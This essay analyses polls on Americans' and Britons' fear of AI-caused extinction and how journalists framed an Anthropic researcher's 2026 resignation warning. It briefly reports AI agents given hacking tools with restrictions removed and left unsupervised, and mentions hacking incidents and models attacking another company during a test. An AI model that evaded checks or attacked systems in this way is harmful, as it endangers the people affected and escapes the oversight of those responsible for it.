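Pollsters measure at least four things that headline writers call fear. Two of these are concern, which is how much a possibility bothers someone, and likelihood, which is whether they expect it to happen. A parent can be very concerned about kidnapping while knowing that strangers hardly ever kidnap children. People can also think something is likely without being concerned about it. In April 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably in part because some expected to benefit.

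Rank is where people place AI among other dangers, such as nuclear war. Salience is where they place it among all the issues they care about, including prices and healthcare. The 27% figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% of those surveyed chose AI as one of their top two issues.

### How 46% and 4% can both be true

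Early in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of those surveyed, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which danger was most likely to cause human extinction, and about 4% chose AI.

People answering the first question can express concern about any number of threats. In a second poll that month, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons and two-thirds about world war, followed by a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%), AI (46%), an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). These shares add up to 418%, so the average respondent was concerned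 about roughly four of the nine.

A poll that lets people choose only one danger can miss their concern about others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that nuclear war will end humanity and a 9% chance that AI will. They would have good reason to be concerned about both, but would name nuclear war as the likeliest. If everyone thought the same, everyone would be concerned about AI but nobody would pick it.

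A question that allows up to three choices should give a result in between. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence". Nuclear war came first with 55%, and AI came fifth, as it had in the 2023 ranking by concern.

AI ranked lower when people judged likelihood. In the April 2023 poll, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which put it seventh of the nine causes. More people thought an asteroid was likely to do so, but more were concerned about AI, perhaps because people are building it.

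The 46% is a reasonable guide to how many people might listen to a warning about AI, and the 4% to how many already rank AI above every other danger. People arguably say they are concerned too readily, since a quarter of the sample was concerned about aliens. One person in ten was concerned about all nine causes, so a general tendency to worry probably explains part of the 46%. It can't explain most of it, because far more people were concerned about AI than about all nine causes.

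### Does the wording change the answer?

YouGov designed its second poll in April 2023 partly to answer critics of the first. In the first poll, before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether to pause its development, and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". This could have put people in a gloomy mood. In the second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved or removed those questions, asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, as 10% did. The share concerned that AI would end humanity was still 46%.

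The pollsters also tested whether wording changed support for a pause. They randomly split the sample among three versions of the question: a plain one, one that mentioned the open letter and its fears, and one that also included the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. Each version went to only about 330 people, too few to reliably detect differences this small. The larger poll a few days earlier had found 69% support using the version that mentioned the letter without the critics' reply. That poll came shortly after the letter's release, so the news may have mattered more than the wording.

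Naming a specific danger seems to have a much larger effect. Before anyone suggested a cause, only 43% of the second sample were concerned about the human race ending. Yet 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland.

In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording includes nuclear weapons, but people answering a survey about technology in their lives may not think of them. A pollster who names AI will therefore find more fear of it than one who waits for people to mention it.

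### What happened between 2023 and 2026

Repeating the same question is the best way to measure change. YouGov (2025) reports that the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares ideological groups in 2023 and September 2026.

**Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, United States)**

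| Date | Who answered | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| March 2025 | Americans | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 2023 | Liberals | 42% |
| 2023 | Conservatives | 45% |
| September 2026 | Liberals | 61% |
| September 2026 | Conservatives | 44% |

The company's other questions need a separate table because their results aren't comparable with these. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) gives the dates and sample for the question about technology in general.

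**Different questions about extinction (YouGov, United States)**

| Question | Date | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race? | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 44% |
| Is AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction? | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | 16% |
| Are you concerned that "a technology" will end the human race? | 18 February – 1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% |

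In the first table, concern about extinction was lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, although AI had become far more capable in between. The table therefore doesn't support the common assumption that fear has climbed steadily since ChatGPT came out. The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 is only slightly larger than chance could produce, since the June figure has a margin of error of about four points and the March figure probably has a similar one.

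The high figure in 2023 may partly reflect news coverage, because the first poll came days after the open letter asking for a pause. If so, concern rises and falls with coverage, and the figures from September 2026 may not last.

### The polls of September 2026

In the first big poll after Coxon's resignation, the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

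These add up to 63%, the figure in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Other reports rounded it up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. His title goes well beyond the results, because the 63% includes people who called the risk moderate, and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Without them, the total is 37%.

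The word "could" also makes the 17% hard to interpret. Some of these people may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others only that it would almost certainly be able to. The second claim is much weaker, since nuclear weapons have arguably had that ability for decades.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also found optimism about scientific advances, but more pessimism overall. Harming people includes far more than extinction, so someone who expects an AI system to cause a fatal accident or empty a few bank accounts could truthfully say they were worried.

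Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, produced the highest figure. It found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording is very cautious, since it covers a threat that is only potential and may never lead to extinction. Few AI researchers would deny that some future system could potentially threaten human survival, even though many consider extinction very unlikely.

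Quinnipiac also asked who would do the harm, a question most pollsters leave out. A majority (52%) were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own and 12% had no opinion. So the 73% can't all be afraid mainly of the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Many of them may be thinking of terrorists, hostile governments or AI companies.

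On 24–28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC instead asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone might say AI is developing too quickly because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, so the result is weaker evidence that people fear extinction. But the sample is good because NORC recruits its panel randomly, whereas YouGov selects respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys, and then weights their answers to match the population.

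Surveys with open sign-up can include people who click through the questions without reading them. Pew Research Center once found that 12% of people under 30 in such a survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. A few careless answers hardly affect a result of 60%, but they could account for much of a small one. In the August 2025 poll, 6% of adults under 30 put a zombie apocalypse among the three likeliest causes of extinction.

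### Before or after Coxon?

To measure the effect of the September warnings, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September. The 63% and 73% figures can't be meaningfully compared with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because the questions were worded differently.

An older poll with similar wording suggests that much of the fear predates the Coxon story. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, commissioned a survey of American voters in which 76% said AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure three years later, after the story, was slightly lower at 73%, though it surveyed all adults rather than only voters.

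Broader attitudes to AI had also soured before he posted anything:

- Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, young adults most of all.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half described themselves as worried.
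- In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov's *AI* (2026), 54% of respondents said advances in AI made them feel cautious and 47% concerned.

At least one measure barely changed. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, and a year later 52% were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. But concern kept rising among young adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

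Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after Coxon's post. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. The warnings evidently didn't change what people expected from AI day to day. They may still have changed what people thought about extinction, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and also fear what later AI systems will do.

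The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll of 18–21 September, is some evidence of a late rise in concern. Together, the polls suggest that Coxon's warning drew far more attention to a fear that tens of millions of Americans already had, and increased that fear, though they don't show by how much.

### Liberals, conservatives, the young and the old

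In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending the human race. By September 2026, liberals were more likely to be concerned, by 17 points. Concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives.

Other polls from that month show a similar partisan gap. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov reports that 53% of Democrats in the poll of 18–21 September called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

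The change on the left is recent. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Donald Trump took office a few weeks later, made AI an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk. The timing is consistent with Democrats distrusting AI because Trump promotes it, but they may also have reacted to data centres, job losses or the politics of the people who run AI companies. The polls don't separate these causes.

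The parties still differ much less over extinction than over many other issues. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain.

The type of question can even change which party appears more worried about AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the limit of three choices could also explain it. Among Democrats, 56% used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also more likely to choose a pandemic. Republicans therefore had more choices left for AI, asteroids and the end of the world foretold in scripture.

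In 2023, age made a bigger difference than party to concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people aged 65 or over. Much of this age gap was not specific to AI, since younger people were also more concerned about human extinction in general (62% to 29%) and about climate change, asteroids and aliens, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. In the youngest group, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% in the oldest.

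The age gap appeared again in August 2025, when 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of those aged 65 or over chose AI as one of three likely causes. Men and women chose it at almost the same rate (16% and 17%), even though 34% of men and only 16% of women in the same survey felt positive about AI. Disliking AI and expecting it to end the world therefore seem to be fairly separate opinions.

People who used AI more were no less worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Perhaps using the tools showed people how capable the tools were, but the early users were probably also younger, and younger people worried more. By August 2026, according to Rutgers, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, about the same as everyone else.

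### Which dangers worry people more?

Extinction is a long way from the top of the list when people also consider immediate harms. YouGov asked about several possible effects of AI in June 2025, and these shares of Americans were very concerned:

| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| The spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| More human dependence on technology | 50% |
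| Less human creativity and drive | 49% |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 46% |
| The end of the human race | 16% |

Four times as many people were very concerned about deepfakes as about human extinction, and nearly three times as many were very concerned about people talking to each other less. This order makes sense if people's concern depends on how likely and how soon they think an outcome is, as well as how bad it would be. They have already seen deepfakes, and most of them don't expect extinction soon, if at all.

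YouGov's early 2026 survey about technology in general had a similar result. It found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, roughly twice the 41% concerned about extinction. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about extinction, about the same as everyone else.

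Worry about jobs is more complicated, because people are more pessimistic about the country's jobs than about their own. In August 2025, YouGov found that 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of those with a job were worried about AI's effect on it. Fears about jobs and extinction also don't always rise together. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, while concern about extinction was rising during the last few months of that period.

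### Trust in the people who build it

Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in those leaders and 29% said they had not much, for a total of 74%. Only 3% said they had a lot.

This distrust had also grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 47% thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025. Most of the increase came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to answer. The share who thought those leaders did represent their interests stayed at 5%.

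Americans have mixed views of AI companies' motives. In a May 2026 poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances.

About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% called such statements marketing. This is compatible with the low trust in AI executives, because people can believe an executive's warning is sincere and trust him less for continuing to sell the product.

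Public confidence in politicians' handling of AI is also low. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### Britain and other countries

On 10 September, within two days of Coxon's post, the British pollster YouGov asked in *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) whether that possibility was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The question is closer to measuring perceived likelihood than concern, but it sets a low bar, because many people might consider a 1% chance of everyone dying realistic. Its results shouldn't be compared with the American figures for concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes worry as growing in Britain too, but the impact of AI includes much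 more than extinction.

The best evidence for comparing more countries is about people's general mood toward AI. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries. Half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited, the highest shares in the survey. The median across the 25 countries was 34%. In South Korea, one of the most technologically advanced countries surveyed, the share was 16%.

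The eight-country survey that Brauner and colleagues cite had similar results. So Americans, who answer most of the polls about AI and extinction, are among the most worried people in the world about AI in general, and their answers are a poor guide to what people in other countries think.

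## How do journalists and commentators frame the story?

Most of the people who told pollsters in September 2026 that they feared AI had presumably heard about the danger from the news, directly or secondhand. Journalists who covered Jacob Coxon's resignation all worked from the same seven posts and the same replies by his colleagues at Anthropic, but they variously framed the story as a confession, a ghost story, a religious delusion and a failure of corporate safety.

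### One resignation, five headlines

Axios ran the headline "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans". The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Both headlines are accurate, but "insiders warn" sounds more reliable than "researcher claims", and Harding also uses "insists" in the subheading. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) put Coxon's accusation against the companies in the headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, and left the possible deaths for later in the article.

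Gizmodo announced that "AI Doomlord" Coxon had begun his media tour, which makes the story about a new celebrity. Newport, a computer scientist who writes popular books about technology, went furthest with the headline "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People". Nobody had threatened anything, and Samuel Marks, one of the colleagues who backed Coxon, had said he was posting in a personal capacity. But Newport's headline does convey, as the others don't, that people who keep building a product they say might kill everyone are imposing a risk on the public as well as describing one.

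The writers also differed over whom to ask about the danger and what anyone should do about it.

| | First quotation from Coxon | Who assesses the danger | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Three Anthropic researchers, and critics without names | Countries change how they review and release powerful models |
| Nolan | "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" | Anthropic staff, OpenAI's chief scientist and an older survey of AI researchers | Companies slow down, perhaps under binding rules |
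| Gizmodo | The word "doomer" is "kind of insane" | Coxon, in interviews with other outlets | Nothing in particular |
| Newport | "gambling with our lives" | Newport himself | Companies stop building one kind of AI agent, customers boycott them, and Congress may step in |

None of the four quotes an AI researcher from outside the companies on how likely extinction is, unless Newport counts. The Daily Wire's later coverage added another remedy when David Sacks demanded that someone investigate Coxon's claims before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

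### The insider's confession

Axios focused on people at AI companies who admit that the technology they are building frightens them. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of them for months and found them increasingly spooked. Axios thought it reckless not to take them seriously, since they see models that the public hasn't, but it also called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". These positions are compatible, because it can be sensible to act on a warning before confirming it. However, knowing how many insiders are worried doesn't help a reader judge whether they are right.

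Ball's 7 October essay for Prospect magazine, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly questioned where the claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. His example is a 9 September interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Geoffrey Hinton said that an estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She might have asked why he thought it was 10% and not 1%.

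Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She has a point. People who train models know a great deal about what the models can do and how they misbehave. But a prediction of extinction depends on whether a misbehaving model could run a chip factory and whether a government would notice in time, and people who train models have no special knowledge of either question.

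Some critics of the confession frame exaggerated too. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, attacks the New York Times for presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything", when two weeks later nothing had changed. He mocks Coxon for spending only four months at Anthropic, which is true but leaves out nearly three years at OpenAI. He also says Coxon's main concern is that software has already become sentient and escaped control. Coxon's posts were about what AI systems would soon be able to do, and the argument for worrying about them doesn't depend on sentience.

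### Campfire stories and prophets

Commentators have long answered warnings about AI by comparing them to fiction. Gizmodo, for example, joked that the best way to hear Coxon's most famous line was from someone sitting by a campfire with a flashlight under their chin. *AI as Social Technology*, a more scholarly essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, traces present debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's, and calls it a scandal that this "dream of the '90s" still shapes them.

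This comparison makes people notice that an idea that sounds like a forecast may have started as the plot of a story. Bender adds that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with such stories, whether or not they mean to. But commentators who make the comparison usually trace the idea back only as far as suits them. Vinge cited the mathematicians I. J. Good and John von Neumann, and an argument isn't wrong because a novelist liked it. The comparison also makes it easy to overlook later evidence. A reader who enjoyed the campfire joke could easily miss Gizmodo's next sentence, which gives Coxon's argument that companies racing each other could end up with AI nobody can control.

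Gizmodo's coverage was mocking but included some useful information. It reported that Coxon hadn't stayed at Anthropic long enough to keep his shares, and it described what he said as "not-at-all breaking news".

In an essay published the day after Coxon resigned, Newport frames the story as one about religion. He thinks the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI hold what the writer Adam Becker calls a technological salvation ideology, and that they see themselves as prophets who will summon a "digital deity" to heal the world or destroy it. This would explain why people build something they fear, which greed does not easily explain. But Newport says he is guessing, and the thread by Marks that he quotes from includes a more ordinary explanation that requires no religious belief, namely commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

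The religious language also distracts from the best part of the essay, which is about software. Newport says the Anthropic researchers are worried about agents, programs built around a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. An agent sends the model its goal and a request for the next step, carries out the answer, records what happened, and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use agents safely. Newport thinks agents are dangerous when their makers give them hacking tools, remove the model's usual restrictions, put few checks on what the program may do, and leave it running unsupervised for days. He compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog.

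This is much closer to a threat model than anything in Coxon's thread, and it leads directly to a remedy, which is to stop building that kind of agent. Newport says the companies could stop with essentially no loss of revenue, but he gives no figures. Much of an agent's value to customers comes from its ability to run unsupervised for long periods, since a customer who has to watch every step doesn't save much time.

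### A safety failure that somebody should fix

Fortune presented OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with a safety problem and a conflict of interest. Nolan discussed Coxon's posts alongside the summer's hacking incidents, after which both companies paused some training to investigate. She also reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Both companies were preparing to go public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. American law would require each to disclose its business risks to investors, perhaps including the risk that its product causes human extinction.

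This frame gives readers the most to check, because it includes dates, documents and named people who can be held responsible. Regulators also know how to deal with a company that cuts corners. But the frame may make the problem look more familiar than it is. Authorities can ground an aircraft with a faulty bolt until someone replaces the bolt. In Nolan's own article, Marks says that nobody can yet align AI dependably and that present methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". If he is right, a regulator could order a company to stop but couldn't tell it what to fix.

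### The quarrel between two camps

On 14 September, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, The Intercept published *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Lennard finds the timing of the executives' calls suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties. She argues that whatever the executives really believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms people already know about, such as pollution from data centres and the use of AI in war. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023.

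Her article includes the people who live next to a data centre, whom Coxon's confession leaves out. But her framing divides people into those who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harm, and many people don't fit that division. Newport doubts that language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, but still thinks they could do enormous damage. Someone can also oppose a nearby data centre both for its water use and for what the company using it is trying to build.

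Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), published at an earlier peak of the argument, describes several factions, some seeking business revenue and others concerned about national security. They address each other as much as the public, and the essay warns that people who miss the subtext will misjudge what is at stake. This was still the better description in September 2026, when Sacks and Lennard both suspected the companies' motives, though they agree about almost nothing else.

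### The race with China

In the week of 22 September, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) calls this the AI race in its most blatant form.

The slogan reflects a real difficulty, since a country that stops on its own doesn't stop anyone else. Coxon said much the same about companies. But the word "race" implies a prize for finishing first. If people can't control a superintelligence, the country that builds it gets no prize, and its rival has as much to fear as everyone else. Politicians who talk about winning assume, usually without saying so, that the control problem will be solved.

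China can also appear in the story as a partner. According to Bode, Coxon told Fox News that Trump could be a great person to make "a good solid deal with China". Bode uses this quote, along with Coxon's agreement with Trump that predictions of climate disaster were overplayed, to discredit Coxon. It's fair to judge Coxon's credibility by his other opinions, but they have little bearing on whether China would sign a deal.

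Sinha thinks the rogue mind and the machine saviour are both "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and make good laws harder to write. He notes that safety fears have taken over the conversation about once a year since the open letter of 2023. The way newsrooms work partly explains this regularity.

### What newsrooms reward

News is about recent change, so a resignation counts as news but an ongoing danger doesn't, however serious it is. This is why journalists could treat an old opinion as a revelation in September, and why so many stories then moved on to the reaction, which was new. Harding, for example, gave the view count, 86 million by Wednesday morning, in her second paragraph.

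At 7:49 on the morning after Coxon's resignation, the website Mediaite published *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits* (Durante, 2026). The rest of the headline quotes Coxon as warning that AI "Will Kill Us All" within a decade, but the article shows that he wrote "could". Less than two hours later, Mediaite published *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026), which uses "may" in the headline and covers the responses of pundits, politicians and investors.

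The difference between "will" and "could" is large, since Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% could still leave a chance of nearly 90% that nobody dies. Durante also wrote that Hubinger had clarified that he thought human extinction was unlikely. Hubinger had said this only about present models, so the correction was too reassuring, just as the headline had been too frightening. Durante also wrongly wrote that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, and Nolan dated Tuesday's posts to Monday. People writing fast often make such mistakes, but others then copy them.

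Journalists also favor conflict. A man who "burns it all down" makes a better headline than Coxon's last posts, which were fairly hopeful about cooperation between companies, or Hubinger's view that Anthropic was trying its best.

Reporters depend on AI companies for information because outsiders can't test a system that hasn't been released. They often have to choose between quoting an employee and quoting someone who is guessing, and when they rely on employees they also pick up their vocabulary. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published in Columbia Journalism Review on 22 October, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who worked out that a hotel's internet password was a room number and a surname, which nobody described as escaping containment or attaining superintelligence. She argues that journalists who write that an AI agent "went rogue" are borrowing a phrase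 that hides the people who built the agent.

The Associated Press, whose style guide many American newsrooms follow, had taken a similar position. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that in the May edition the agency told journalists to explain what an "AI agent" is used for when they write about one. In September it warned them that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and advised them to say what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

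The advice to use plainer wording is good, whatever one thinks about extinction. "OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test that OpenAI was running" is a better sentence than "AI goes rogue" because it makes clear who was responsible. But plainer wording doesn't make the event less worrying. A machine can do harm without wanting anything, as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory did when it ruined its owner. And the child with the password is harmless mainly because the child used the access to play *Roblox* rather than to do damage.

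Journalists learn to give both sides of a dispute, which misleads people when one side has much better evidence. In a 2004 study, the researchers Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles on global warming from leading American newspapers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to it and the view that it is entirely natural, although most climate scientists had long agreed that human activity was a cause.

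It is harder to say what a balanced story about AI extinction would look like, since researchers disagree about the risk. A programme that pairs someone who expects extinction with someone who calls it nonsense leaves out the typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who put the risk at 5%. A story that quotes three worried employees and gives critics a single line tilts towards alarm. A debate between an executive who promises paradise and another who fears apocalypse looks balanced but leaves out people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, which both executives assume.

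Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, makes the opposite complaint to Bode's. He thinks respected outlets, including The New York Times and NPR, too often play AI down, and cites a writer who lists ChatGPT's faults and admits never having used it. Bode and Mounk may both be right, about different articles. But complaints from both sides don't show that coverage is about right, because people who feel strongly will complain about good coverage as well as bad. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side.

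In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in The Irish Times, Linehan (2026) wrote that the coverage left readers without strong feelings "uncomfortably short on answers".

### What researchers have counted

Finding out how common a frame is requires choosing a set of articles in advance and going through all of them. A collection of striking headlines can't show this, because they were picked for being striking.

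Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, taken from free, widely read English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers used software to sort more than 49,000 sentences by the kind of scene the words describe, such as someone giving a warning, and then read part of the material more closely. After the launch, attention to AI rose tenfold from an already high level. Experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and AI became more closely associated with danger.

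In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines from British news media between January and May 2023 and grouped them by theme. They found that the headlines gave a contradictory picture of AI, as about to solve society's problems and also about to cause terrible ones. Headlines are worth studying because many people read nothing else. But an editor often writes them, and Roe and Perkins can't show whether the articles were calmer.

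The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that their journalists were fascinated by systems such as ChatGPT, but wrote about AI in a more nuanced and critical way than people had assumed. This can be consistent with the finding that coverage became more about danger, because a reporter who stops believing a company's promises will probably write more about what could go wrong.

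Horváthová's (2025) master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, deals specifically with extinction. She closely reads a selection of British articles that present AI as an existential risk, examining who gets to speak in them and who doesn't. She concludes that the media help to construct myths about technology, and discusses how pressure to attract readers pushes editors towards fear and novelty. A close reading of selected articles can show how such stories work, but not how often newspapers print them.

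Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reviewed scholarly papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 papers. After they removed duplicates and papers that weren't really about the subject, 81 peer-reviewed papers remained, and at least two of them read each one. They judged many of the claims bold and poorly supported. The papers often defined AI by comparing it with humans, or treated consciousness as inevitable once machines became capable enough. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political support such a future would need.

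They point out that a probability sounds precise and impartial, and makes the person who gives it sound like an expert, even if the number is only an opinion. Hubinger's 10% estimate had this effect.

Bareis and colleagues say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but their review's sample leaves these out, a limitation they partly acknowledge. The review therefore doesn't cover *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or *AI 2027*, which journalists are far more likely to have read than an academic journal. It also reports findings in phrases like "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution", so it is hard to tell whether a fault was in twenty of the papers or sixty.

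The three large studies of news all end by September 2023, three years before Coxon's posts, so they did not measure how many stories in September 2026 used each frame or what share of the people quoted worked for AI companies. They also did not test how frames affect readers. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by randomly giving people either the Axios version of the resignation or Newport's, then asking them how likely extinction is, who is to blame and what the government should do. Until someone does that, claims that the press frightened the public or made it complacent are guesses.

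### The missing quadrant

On 10 November, the researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) proposed a way out of the argument between the two camps. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced their new research organisation and described its position with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay the effects of a new ability, such as laws, professional habits and the time people need to learn.

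People in the top left think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They include many AI executives and, to the researchers' surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow the technology down. People in the bottom right take existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues see too little work in the top right, where they place themselves because they think AI is transformative but institutions will set the pace.

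Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine to explain how enthusiasts and sceptics differ. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic replies that the delay comes from clinical trials, which take years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and his colleagues agree with the sceptic, then ask whether trials could be made faster without making them less safe. They want many defences against AI risk, not only alignment, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb damage and recover.

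Narayanan and Kapoor had made much of this argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* argues against treating AI as something like a separate species. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In the new piece, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. When they tested whether AI agents could already do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

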